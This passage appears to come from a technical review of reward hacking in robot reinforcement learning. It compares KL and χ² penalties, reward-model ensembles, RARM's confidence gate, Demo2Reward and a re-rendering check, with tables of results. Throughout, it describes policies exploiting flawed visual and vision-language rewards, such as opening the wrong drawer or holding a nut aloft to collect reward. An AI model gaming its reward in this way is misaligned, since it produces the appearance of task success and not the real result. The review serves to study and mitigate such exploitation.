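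For example, suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the new policy spends 10% of its time in scenes that made up 0.01% of the initial policy's experience. Then χ² is about 100, and the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward rises by more than 4.4 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no action-level penalty can give such a guarantee.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs in four simulated environments, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

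| Environment | Initial policy | No penalty | Action-level KL | State-action χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty, but in glucose control and pandemic response, the action-level penalty did not meaningfully improve on the initial policy. None of these environments involves a robot arm or a visual reward model. The guarantee also applies to average true reward, which, like a success rate, can rise while wrong-object failures become more common.

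### Estimating the difference from images

An engineer can read action probabilities from the two policies, but not how often each policy visits a given state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use a classifier to estimate the ratio of the two visit frequencies, as Rank2Reward does. They acknowledge that this makes the method harder to use.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original implementation trained the classifier too little, leaving its estimates too inaccurate to keep policies out of states the initial policy had never visited. Training the classifier longer greatly reduced the time policies spent in those states. In the glucose and pandemic environments, the classifier flagged no unvisited states, and Liu and colleagues couldn't tell whether there were none or the classifier had missed them. Their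 upper bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strength λ using the true reward, which nobody has during real training. In some cases no λ works. Suppose the initial policy earns a proxy reward of 10, a good policy earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and an exploit earns 20 at a divergence of 3. After the penalty, the good policy scores higher than the initial one only if λ is below 4/2 = 2, but higher than the exploit only if λ is above 6/1 = 6. If the exploit's divergence were 6 instead, any λ between 1.5 and 2 would work.

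Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for a suitable λ in four grid worlds. With one way of turning learned values into action probabilities, they found a suitable λ in all ten runs of one world and in no runs of the other three. With another, the share of runs with a suitable λ ranged from 0% to 60%. One of the worlds was a version of the tomato task on which Laidlaw and colleagues had succeeded. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Opryshko and colleagues compared three finished policies, while training with the penalty might produce a compromise policy that scores better than all three.

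A classifier that uses camera images can also tell demonstrations from rollouts by features unrelated to the robot's behaviour. Yang and colleagues say that theirs is sensitive to changes in the background. If the demonstrations come from a sunny morning and the rollouts from a cloudy afternoon, the lighting alone may be enough to tell them apart. If the classifier outputs D = 0.001 for every rollout frame, it adds −6.9α to the reward everywhere. This constant penalty doesn't steer the policy away from any particular scene, so the protection disappears even though the classifier is almost perfectly accurate.

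*SR-Reward*, by Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), avoids training a classifier against the policy. It learns from demonstrations alone how often the expert visits each state and action, and uses that frequency as the reward. Training also includes slightly altered copies of the demonstrated states and actions, with lower targets for copies further from the originals. This lowers the reward just outside the demonstrations but not in more distant states, so a robot that explores can reach states where the reward is still too high. Azad and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for learning from recorded data. The method also needs the expert's actions, and the experiments used simulator states instead of images.

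### Costs of staying close

A robot that must resemble its demonstrations will have trouble improving on them. If every demonstrator lifts a cup over an obstacle, sliding it around the side produces unfamiliar scenes and is penalised even if it is faster and safer. The same problem arises when the robot must recover from a mistake that no demonstrator made. The classifier's low score for a dropped cup gives the robot a reason to leave that scene but may not indicate how. Penalising departures from the initial policy has a similar drawback. In image generation, *GARDO* (2025) reports that KL penalties limit exploitation but often slow learning and discourage exploration.

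Videos of people are far more plentiful than robot videos, but they create a further problem for demonstration-based penalties. A classifier can separate them from rollouts by whether the picture contains a hand or a gripper, so its output is nearly constant on robot frames, as with the lighting. Yang and colleagues suggest using image representations that ignore the difference between hands and grippers.

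Yang and colleagues also trained a version of Rank2Reward on 20,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person human videos. In this version, the classifier instead judged whether a frame and a goal image came from the same clip, so hands appeared on both sides of the comparison. On four held-out clips, the reward generally rose when the goal image came from the same clip and stayed lower when it came from another. They did not train a robot on this version, so it is unknown whether its classifier would keep a policy away from scenes that the ranking network overrates.

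## Penalizing or withholding rewards the model is unsure of

Methods that keep a robot close to its demonstrations or its initial policy also discourage new behaviour that the reward model would have scored correctly. Pessimism instead lowers the reward only where the reward model is likely to be wrong, so a new behaviour can still earn reward if its score is reliable. This requires estimating how uncertain each score is, but most reward models output only the score.

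### Combining several reward models

The usual way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn the same task from different random initializations or different parts of the data. The models should agree on scenes that the data covers well. On other scenes they extrapolate differently, so disagreement is a sign that their scores are unreliable.

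If the ensemble members' errors are independent, even a plain average helps. In the earlier example of a robot that encounters a thousand kinds of failure, the highest-scoring failure got about 0.85, more than a success. Averaging five such models cuts the errors' standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.09, which lowers the highest failure score to about 0.49.

Averaging helps less when most models overrate the same scene. Suppose ten models score a robot holding a nut in the air, and eight output 0.9 while two output 0.1. When the nut is partly on the peg, all ten output 0.6. The variance of the scores for the first scene is 0.114. The table compares the two scenes under three rules, the last with two settings.

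| Rule | Nut held in the air | Nut partly on the peg |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus 2 × variance | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Holding the nut in the air scores higher than putting it on the peg when the reward is the mean or the mean minus the variance. Putting it on the peg scores higher with the minimum or the larger variance penalty.

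### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an opponent who chooses how much weight each member gets and tries to make the reward as low as possible. The opponent starts from equal weights, p, and pays β for each unit of KL divergence between p and the new weights, Q. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

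r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

This is the policy's optimization problem from earlier with the direction reversed. The solution therefore has the same form, except that it multiplies each member's weight by exp(−r/β) and so favours low scores. Substituting it back gives

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is large, changing the weights costs too much, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. Between these extremes, the formula is approximately

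r̃ ≈ mean − variance/(2β)

which is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution. For the nut in the air, the exact and approximate versions compare as follows.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.40 |

At β = 0.05, the variance penalty lowers the reward far below 0.1, the lowest score any of the ten models gave, so no weighted average of their scores could produce it.

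Hahami and colleagues set β to the weight of the KL penalty in policy training, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a separate variance penalty. They note that β and the KL weight could differ. When the KL penalty is strong, β is large and using the mean works nearly as well as any other rule.

The same paper shows that uncertainty can also raise the reward. If an engineer treats the exponentiated reward as evidence about which behaviour is best and averages it over the ensemble, the resulting reward for normally distributed scores is the mean plus variance/(2β). The exponential gives too much weight to high scores, just as it did to lucky outcomes in the hard tug example. A policy that optimizes this reward would seek out scenes on which the ensemble members disagree.

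Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. With K members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. A penalty that should be 0.10 could easily be 0.03 or 0.17.

### Where the ensemble evidence comes from

Most tests of these rules use language models. Hahami and colleagues credit the rules to Coste and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the pessimistic ones reduced exploitation of language reward models. They also cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, in which ensembles helped but their members sometimes failed in the same ways. Taking the minimum could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists further work on language-model rewards, including methods that prompt a model for a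 confidence score instead of training several models.

Gadot, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design*, apply a stricter rule to a language model that assembles image-generation software. They train several reward models on different splits of the data. If the standard deviation of the models' scores exceeds a threshold, the reward is zero; otherwise, it is the mean score. A robot engineer who copies this rule has to check where zero falls in the reward range. In Robometer's recipe, each ordinary step earns between −1 and 0, so an uncertain step given zero would earn at least as much as any other ordinary step.

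Closer to robotics, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer exploits in grid worlds and also tests simulated walking and hopping bodies. However, its ensemble consists of value networks, which estimate future reward and all learn from the same reward signal. If a visual reward model kept overrating a scene, the value networks would probably converge on the same wrong value as the robot visited that scene more often, and the uncertainty penalty would shrink.

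### Uncertainty from a single visual model

PROGRESSOR, the progress model that Ayalew and colleagues correct with push-back, needs only one network. It predicts a normal distribution over progress, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the robot's reward is

r = μ − 0.4 H

where H is the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. For a normal distribution, H = log σ + 1.42, so a wide prediction lowers the reward.

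If σ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the change in the penalty raises the reward by 0.4 × log 10, or 0.92, almost as much as completing the task from start to end. A policy could therefore gain more by seeking out scenes with narrow predictions than by doing the task.

The entropy penalty favors narrow predictions, which is harmless only if those predictions are also accurate, and the training targets don't ensure that. On demonstration frames, the target for σ depends on the number of frames between the start and goal images, with a lower limit. Push-back gives rollout frames a similarly narrow target. The network may therefore learn to make narrow predictions for unfamiliar scenes once the robot has visited them, which would weaken the penalty.

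Ayalew and colleagues found that, even without push-back, PROGRESSOR beat every earlier method they tested at opening a drawer and reaching a position. The entropy penalty may have helped, but they kept its weight at 0.4 in their published ablations, so its contribution is unknown.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, check one vision-language model against itself. The model estimates progress once by comparing the current scene with the start and once by comparing it with the goal. The team observed that the two estimates tend to agree in familiar scenes and diverge in unfamiliar ones. An optional step converts the difference into a weight,

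w = exp(−α D²)

where D is the difference between the estimates divided by their average, and α sets how strict the check is. When w is near zero, the progress estimate stays at its previous value.

With α = 5, estimates of 0.55 and 0.50 give a weight of 0.96, so the new estimate counts almost fully. Estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 give a weight of 0.04, so progress hardly changes. The check can't catch an error that affects both comparisons. For example, a scene with the wrong drawer open might look both far from the start and close to the goal.

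*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes a plain average of three estimates from one model, adding a comparison with the previous frame, and uses the average as the potential in potential-based shaping. This limits the drift that builds up when a model estimates progress one step at a time, but it doesn't lower the score when the estimates disagree.

### RARM's confidence gate

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) withholds uncertain rewards instead of subtracting a penalty. Its Reference-Anchored Reward Model (RARM) is a network that compares two five-frame clips. It learns from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data. The network is trained to give a high matching score to two clips from the same stretch of a video, and a low score if they come from different stretches or different videos, or if one of them runs backward.

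For a new task, the user supplies one successful demonstration. The method cuts it into overlapping clips r₁, r₂, … and assigns each clip a progress value π_j between 0 and 1 according to its position in time. During training, RARM compares the robot's latest clip, c_t, with every clip in the demonstration. If g is the matching score and j\* is the best match, the progress estimate p_t follows the rule

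p_t = π_j\* if g(c_t, r_j\*) ≥ δ_j\* and π_j\* > p_(t−1)

p_t = p_(t−1) otherwise

The robot earns 1 whenever p_t rises and 0 otherwise. The confidence threshold δ_j is 0.5 below the highest score that demonstration clip j gets against any clip in the same demonstration. Each clip needs its own threshold because distinctive motions get higher scores than slow or uneventful ones.

Under this rule, each new estimate has to exceed the highest one so far to earn a reward. Holding a nut in the air can therefore earn a reward only once, and repeatedly opening and closing a drawer doesn't keep earning rewards either.

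The rule has its own weaknesses. A single false match near the end of the demonstration removes the reward for every earlier stage the robot has yet to complete. The robot isn't penalized for dropping an object or rewarded for picking it up again. Each rise earns a reward of 1 regardless of its size, so a robot that advances through twenty clips one at a time earns twenty times as much as one that jumps straight to the last.

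### RARM's results and the effect of the gate

Yang and colleagues used RARM to train policies from scratch on nine simulated tasks, four from Meta-World and five from LIBERO-10. They did five runs of a million steps for each task, and RARM had the highest overall success rate of the reward models they compared. They also tested how well the LIBERO-10 policies recovered when something displaced the arm mid-episode. The table gives success rates averaged over four runs.

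| Reward model used in training | No displacement | 10 cm | 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARM | 95.6% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| Robometer | 48.8% | 34.7% | 23.7% |
| GVL | 45.1% | 26.3% | 17.5% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 23.2% | 15.1% |

RARM's policies did best at every distance, but a 20 cm displacement halved the success rates of both the RARM and Robometer policies. RARM's advantage therefore comes from learning the task better overall rather than from a special ability to recover.

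All the simulated policies also received the simulator's success signal. With RARM, they received a reward of 5 for success and a penalty of 0.5 for each step. The results therefore show that a gated visual reward works well alongside a true success signal, but they don't show that the gate would prevent exploitation without one.

Removing the gate made learning worse on the two tasks where the team tried it, one from each benchmark. Using the raw matching score as the reward at every step did worse on all nine tasks, but that variant also rewards the robot for staying where it is, so it changes two things at once.

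After 90 training episodes on a physical two-armed robot, the policy trained with RARM folded a shirt successfully in 25 of 30 attempts, compared with 9 for Robometer and 7 for a plain success-or-failure reward. Yang and colleagues also compared the rewards for one successful and one failed attempt. Under each model, an attempt earned a point whenever the model's progress estimate passed its previous maximum. The table shows the failed attempt's total divided by the successful one's.

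| Reward model | Failure-to-success reward ratio |
|---|---|
| RARM | 0.50 |
| VIP | 0.82 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.84 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| GVL | 0.97 |
| RARM without the gate | about 1.89 |

Without the gate, the failed attempt would have earned almost twice as much reward as the successful one. However, these figures come from a single pair of rollouts, and another pair could give quite different ratios. The counting method also disadvantages the other models, because it ignores any drop in their estimates after a failure and counts a tiny upward fluctuation as much as a large increase.

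### When several models make the same mistake

All of these methods assume that a reward model's errors come with measurable uncertainty. An ensemble's disagreement reflects only the errors that differ between members. If every member overrates a scene by 0.4, the mean and the minimum are both 0.4 too high, and the variance doesn't change.

Even partly shared errors remove much of the benefit. In the example with a thousand kinds of failure, five models with independent errors lower the top failure's score to 0.49. If they share half of the error variance, the score drops only to 0.70, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.66. If they share 90%, the score stays at or above 0.81 however many models are used, so a failure still outscores success.

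Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments suggest that reward models largely share wrong-object errors. Robometer and RoboReward-8B come from different teams and give different kinds of output, yet both score the wrong drawer about as high as the right one. The table gives their average scores on the initial policy's rollouts, with RoboReward's grades rescaled to 0–1. The figures for other failures are calculated from the averages over all rollouts.

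| Outcome | Robometer | RoboReward-8B | Mean of the two | Lower of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

Neither the mean nor the minimum of the two models' scores would separate the wrong drawer from the right one. Penalizing the raw difference between the scores would make the problem worse. The models disagree most about failures in which the robot achieves little, so the penalty would mainly lower the scores of those rollouts and leave wrong-object failures further above the average.

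Part of the disagreement between the two models is a difference in scale, which an engineer would remove first. If each model's scores are rescaled so that other failures average 0 and successes average 1, wrong-object failures average 0.93 from Robometer and 1.00 from RoboReward. The models then agree closely, but both wrongly score these failures about as high as successes. This calculation uses class averages, and nobody has trained a policy on the two models combined.

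A likely cause is that the models learned from similar data. Lee and colleagues built RoboReward's training set from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena, two large sources of real-robot recordings. Other teams building general-purpose reward models will probably use some of the same public recordings. RoboReward and Robometer were also both trained on failure examples created with instructions borrowed from other tasks, so RoboReward's training set may have the same shortage of neighbouring-object failures that Luo and colleagues suspect in Robometer's.

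Ensembles of more varied reward models might do better. In Luo and colleagues' stacking runs with a frozen network, training on LIV clearly increased wrong-object failures in all four runs with a blue decoy, but in none with a near-red one. Training on Robometer increased them in two of five runs with the near-red decoy and in none with the blue one. Combining the two models might therefore catch errors that either would miss alone. But training on LIV didn't clearly raise success with the near-red decoy either, so its scores there may carry little information.

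RARM could have the same blind spot for a different reason. Yang and colleagues tested it on a simulated pulling task using a demonstration with a different type of object, and policies learned about as well as with the usual demonstration. This makes demonstrations easier to supply, but a network that confidently matches clips of different objects might also report a confident match when the robot moves the wrong object.

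The team also altered images from a successful rollout by adding glare, a green tint, a black box or a change of viewpoint, and the progress estimates barely changed. The gate therefore tolerates these disturbances when the robot succeeds, but the test doesn't show whether it would withhold reward when the arm blocks the camera's view of the objects.

### Gates that withhold too much

A gate is useful only if it rejects enough exploits for each success it loses. On the drawer task, Robometer's success test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. For success to be rewarded more often than wrong-object failure, an added gate would have to pass the accepted failures at less than 82% of the rate at which it passes the accepted successes. A gate based on confidence can't do this if the model is equally confident about both.

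A stricter gate doesn't solve the problem, because it also removes useful rewards. When Yang and colleagues made RARM's threshold so strict that only near-copies of the demonstration counted, progress rarely rose, so the visual reward became almost as sparse as a success signal alone. Policies learned less well than with the normal gate. Even under the normal gate, a robot that finds a different way to do the task could lose its progress reward, because its clips may not match the demonstration.

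On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues tested an overly strict rule that set Robometer's score to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moved by more than 1 mm. The rule doesn't estimate uncertainty, but it withholds reward as an uncertainty penalty would. It was aimed at wrong-object failures, but 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes also moved another drawer by more than 1 mm, so the rule would have denied them reward too. In one training run with this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 of 512 rollouts. Wrong-object failures also fell, from 72 to 29, mostly because the robot more often accomplished nothing.

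### The cost of running several reward models

Ensembles of large reward models take a lot of memory and computation. On a test rollout of 125 images, Yang and colleagues measured up to 100 milliseconds per frame and 13.2 gigabytes of graphics memory for Robometer, up to 300 milliseconds and 19 gigabytes for Robo-Dopamine, and less than 10 milliseconds and 5.1 gigabytes for RARM. Keeping five models of Robometer's size in memory would take 66 gigabytes, and scoring a frame with one after another could take half a second. On the physical robot, RARM updated the reward about five times a second.

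The delay matters most when the reward model also decides when an episode ends. If the robot gets a single reward at the end, the computer can run the ensemble while someone resets the scene. In either case, the ensemble takes more memory and more training than a single model.

Hahami and colleagues describe two designs that save computation by sharing almost all of the network. One trains several small output layers on top of a single frozen network. The other computes a distribution for the last layer directly, so one pass gives both a score and a variance. In both designs, any detail the shared network fails to capture is missing from every score. If it represents the middle and upper drawers almost identically, the output layers can't reliably distinguish them and may all give the same wrong score.

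No robot study appears to have trained policies for long against an ensemble of visual reward models while measuring the true outcome separately. RARM's runs last a million steps, but they use one model and include a true success signal. For the stacking task, Luo and colleagues used an ensemble of three small networks, trained on labels from the simulator, as the success classifier. They don't report a comparison with a single network, so it is unclear whether using three contributed to the good results.

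## Correcting the reward before training begins

Uncertainty penalties do little about errors that a reward model makes confidently, and wrong-object failures appear to be errors of this kind. An engineer can instead look for such errors before policy training starts, change the reward to correct them, and then freeze it. This gives the policy a fixed goal, unlike a reward model that is retrained on new rollouts. But the engineer has to anticipate the failures that the policy would otherwise find.

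### Making failures out of successes

Most robot videos show successes, so several teams manufacture failures from them. To train ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues play a T-frame demonstration forward to a random frame i and then backward for a random number of frames. The forward frames keep the label t/T, and the frame t steps into the backward part gets the target

(i − t)/T

When a 200-frame video plays forward to frame 120 and then backward for 40 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. If the gripper closes on a cup at frame 120, the backward part looks like the robot letting go of the cup. Zhang and colleagues also pair videos with instructions for unrelated tasks and set the target to zero in every frame.

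For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues kept the videos unchanged and altered the instructions. A vision-language model first described a successful video in detail. A language model then proposed instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all, and a final check discarded any proposal whose grade didn't fit the video. This method and cutting successful videos short together produced 54,135 examples. To measure how much these examples helped, the team trained the 4-billion-parameter model on three versions of the data. The table gives the average error on the five-point scale.

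| Training data | All test videos | RoboArena test videos |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without the shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on the manufactured failures cut the overall error by about 40%. However, many of the failures in the test set came from the same procedure, so a model trained without manufactured failures had few training examples of the kind it had to grade. On RoboArena, which contains human-graded rollouts of real policies, including natural failures, the manufactured examples made no difference. All three versions trained on other RoboArena failures, so the comparison doesn't show how well manufactured failures work when real ones are missing.

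Which failures the training set contains also matters. Luo and colleagues recommend including examples in which the robot performs the requested action on the wrong object, such as a video of the middle drawer opening, paired with the instruction "open the top drawer" and a low grade. Changing instructions could produce many such pairs with little effort, but they did not test this. RoboReward already trains on changed instructions but still gives nearly the same grade whichever drawer the robot opens.

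One shortcut needs no new training data. It scores each rollout under the real instruction and subtracts the rollout's score under an instruction that names the wrong drawer. This should penalize opening the wrong drawer, but in testing it made the ranking worse because the reward model, Robometer, doesn't distinguish the correct drawer from the wrong one. Robometer scored successes 0.07 lower under the real instruction than under the wrong one, and wrong-object failures 0.02 higher. After the subtraction, a success outscored a wrong-object failure in only 19% of pairs.

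### Adding real failures

Tian and colleagues argue that manufactured failures are a poor substitute for real ones, because they don't show how a policy goes wrong as it reacts to its own mistakes. In the comparison described earlier, which covered 723 RoboArena tasks, the three reward models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking and placing, but on 52–62% for tool use. In a recording from the researchers' laboratory, a robot had to put a lid on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the rollout high scores.

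Missing failure data may not be the cause of the decline, since tool use is also harder to judge. Tian and colleagues therefore added examples of failure to the prompt of one of the models, GVL (using GPT-5). Written descriptions of common failures had little effect. Adding images from real failed rollouts improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures like grasping the wrong object are easy to see.

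Images alone weren't enough for tool use and pouring. Accuracy on these tasks rose by about 10% when the examples also included a reward for each moment of the failed rollout. Nobody had labelled the rollouts with these rewards, so the team had GVL score each pair of rollouts ten times and kept scores that matched the human evaluator's ranking.

The failure examples came from the same tasks that GVL ranked, so these gains are for tasks whose typical failures someone has already recorded. Tian and colleagues also didn't train a policy on the improved scores. Still, the result shows that a frozen model can use its visual input better when it has a few relevant failures for comparison.

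Tian and colleagues also argue that estimating a reward model's uncertainty can't replace collecting failures, even if it takes fewer resources. An engineer who has only successful videos can't measure how often the model accepts failures, and so can't tell whether its confidence is justified.

### Rewriting the instruction with Demo2Reward

A vision-language model's scores also depend on the wording of its instruction, which is much easier to change than its weights. Gumbsch and colleagues corrected the instructions in their nut, can and pot-lid experiments with their method, Demo2Reward. It needs three demonstrations per task in simulation and ten on the physical robot, each labeled with the moment it succeeds.

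The success detector first judges finished and unfinished clips cut from these demonstrations. A second vision-language model, called the meta-critic, then receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the success detector's error rates and five clips that the detector misjudged. It writes a new instruction, the detector judges the clips again, and the new wording replaces the old one only if it scores higher on

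TNR + 0.01 · TPR

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unfinished clips that the detector rejects, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finished clips that it accepts. TPR has a small weight because false positives do more harm than false negatives in reinforcement learning. The search runs for 100 steps.

It also lets a useless instruction outscore a useful one. An instruction that makes the detector output 0 for every clip scores 1.00, just short of the maximum of 1.01, while one that accepts every finished clip and only 2% of unfinished ones scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search rarely recovers once it reaches an instruction that always produces 0, so they run ten searches, five with each of two sizes of meta-critic, and keep the best result.

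The final instructions eliminated false positives on the demonstration clips for all four tasks for which the team reports false-positive results. The share of finished clips that the detector accepted changed as follows.

| Task | Original instruction | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Can into a container | 100% | 68.8% |
| Square nut onto a peg | 33.3% | 6.7% |
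| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% | 41.3% |

The new instruction for the can requires the gripper to have let go and stopped moving, which rules out the earlier error of accepting a can that the robot had only picked up. The original instruction for the stick-pulling task never produced a reward, but the search still found a better instruction.

Better instructions led to better policies. The experiments used four simulated MetaWorld tasks, with ten runs per method and one reward at the end of each episode. Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% and outperformed every other visual reward tested. On pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it did nearly as well as training on the true reward. It also matched or beat the original instruction with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

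On the physical arm, policies trained with Demo2Reward put the lid on the pot about as often as policies trained on a hand-written success test, and 20% more often than those trained on the original instruction. The success test checks only whether the gripper, which starts holding the lid, comes within a few centimetres of a target position. The measured success rate could therefore include attempts that left the lid crooked.

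### Instructions that fit the model instead of the task

Some rewritten instructions are strange. One describes a blue stick as red, and an alternative instruction for closing a box requires the box to be off the table. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording matches how the model perceives the scene. Policies trained with the alternative instructions did about as well as the others, so the odd criteria evidently did little harm. But the team acknowledges that an instruction chosen because it fits three recordings may stop working when the camera or lighting changes.

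Even ordinary rewording of an instruction can change a reward model's score. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, had reward models grade the same robot videos under 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. They counted how often one video received both a failing grade (1 or 2) and a passing one (4 or 5).

| Model | Synonyms | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
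|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.3% | 25.7% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 11.4% |

Demo2Reward uses Qwen3-VL-8B as its success detector. Because the model is sensitive to wording, the search can find better instructions by rewording them, but a good instruction may succeed only because of a phrase that works on certain videos.

Jeung and colleagues reduced the contradictions by averaging scores over several paraphrases, which takes more queries. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with a penalty on differences between its scores for paraphrases. On the harder rewrites in the last column, its contradictions fell from 20.0% of videos to 5.7%. The training also included correct grades, which may account for most of the improvement. RoboReward-4B, which started from a model of the same family and size and was trained on grades alone, contradicted itself on only 8.6% of videos.

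A consistent score can still be wrong. Demo2Reward is also limited because all its negative examples come from the early parts of successful demonstrations. These examples can reveal that the detector accepts a nut in mid-air, since every demonstration includes that scene, but none of them shows the robot opening the wrong drawer.

### A check on the initial policy's own failures

The initial policy's rollouts do contain such failures, and an engineer can collect them before training. Luo and colleagues turn the reweighting rule into a check with four steps:

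1. Run the initial policy on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward that the policy would train on.
4. Flag the reward if the average score of wrong-object failures exceeds that of the rollouts they compete with.

These are all of the rollouts on the drawer task, but only the correct stacks on the stacking task. The check takes 120 to 512 rollouts, while a training run takes 5,040. In simulation, the labels come from the positions of the objects, and on a physical robot, a person can supply them by watching the videos.

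Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, and its prediction was right in all of them. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. The table shows the seven studies with unmodified rewards. The last column gives the percentage-point change in wrong-object failures compared with training on the true outcome.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Competing score | Flagged | Made before training | Extra wrong-object failures |
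|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | No | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | Yes | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes | +9.2 |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | No | +5.3 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | Yes | +68.8 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | Yes | 0 |
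| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in second position | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | Yes | 0 |

The 0.45 in the last row is a weighted average of the scores for the two decoy colours.

The nine studies aren't fully independent tests, because they cover only two tasks and several start from the same policy. But the predictions included both trouble and no trouble, and predicting trouble every time would have been wrong in the last two rows.

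The check predicts the direction of the change but not its size. On the first drawer layout, wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the average with Robometer, 0.16 with RoboReward-8B and 0.07 with Robometer's recipe, yet all three rewards added 9 to 10 points. One likely reason is that the training algorithm rescales its estimates of how much better each action did than expected, so a small but consistent advantage can have as much effect as a large one.

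Someone also has to choose the right comparison. Comparing wrong stacks with all rollouts would have flagged the harmless placement in the sixth row. In the last row, checking the near-red episodes separately would have raised a false alarm, because wrong stacks outscore correct ones in those episodes. Luo and colleagues avoided both mistakes because they knew the policy chooses mostly by position.

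The check also gives a clear result on real video. In the initial drawer policy's 120 trials on the physical arm, wrong-object failures scored 0.50 above the average, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.67. The interval is wide because there were only 10 such failures, but it lies well above zero.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check flags a reward, the scores of the policy's failures also suggest what to change. A robot that opens the wrong drawer scores highly because it moves an object the instruction doesn't name. Luo and colleagues therefore remove that movement from the images before scoring them.

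The simulator stores the full state at each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. After the rollout, the program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position in each stored state, leaves the robot and the named object where they were, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images with the same instruction. If the instruction names the middle drawer but the robot pulled out the upper one, the new images show the robot's arm in the same place, the upper drawer back where it started, and the middle drawer still shut. This method requires no outcome labels and no change to the reward model.

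On the initial drawer policy's rollouts, re-rendering lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The average over all rollouts was 0.27 after re-rendering, so the check no longer flagged the reward. On the stacking placement where Robometer had done the most harm, the score for wrong stacks dropped from 0.67 to 0.01. These are the other two of the nine studies, and training confirmed both predictions.

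The table shows the results for each task. As a control, the team re-rendered the final images without moving anything back.

| Task and policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking, initial policy | 19% | 20% |
| Stacking, re-rendered reward (3 runs) | 80–83% | 0% |
| Stacking, rendered again without the reset (3 runs) | 1–23% | 37–71% |
| Drawer, initial policy | 17% | 14% |
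| Drawer, re-rendered reward (3 runs) | 31–32% | 14–18% |
| Drawer, rendered again without the reset (1 run) | 28% | 26% |

The control shows the improvement comes from putting the objects back, not from rendering the images twice. On the drawer task, the re-rendered reward did as well as the simulator's completion signal on both outcomes. It also preserves the reward for successful rollouts that nudge another drawer, unlike the rule that cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved.

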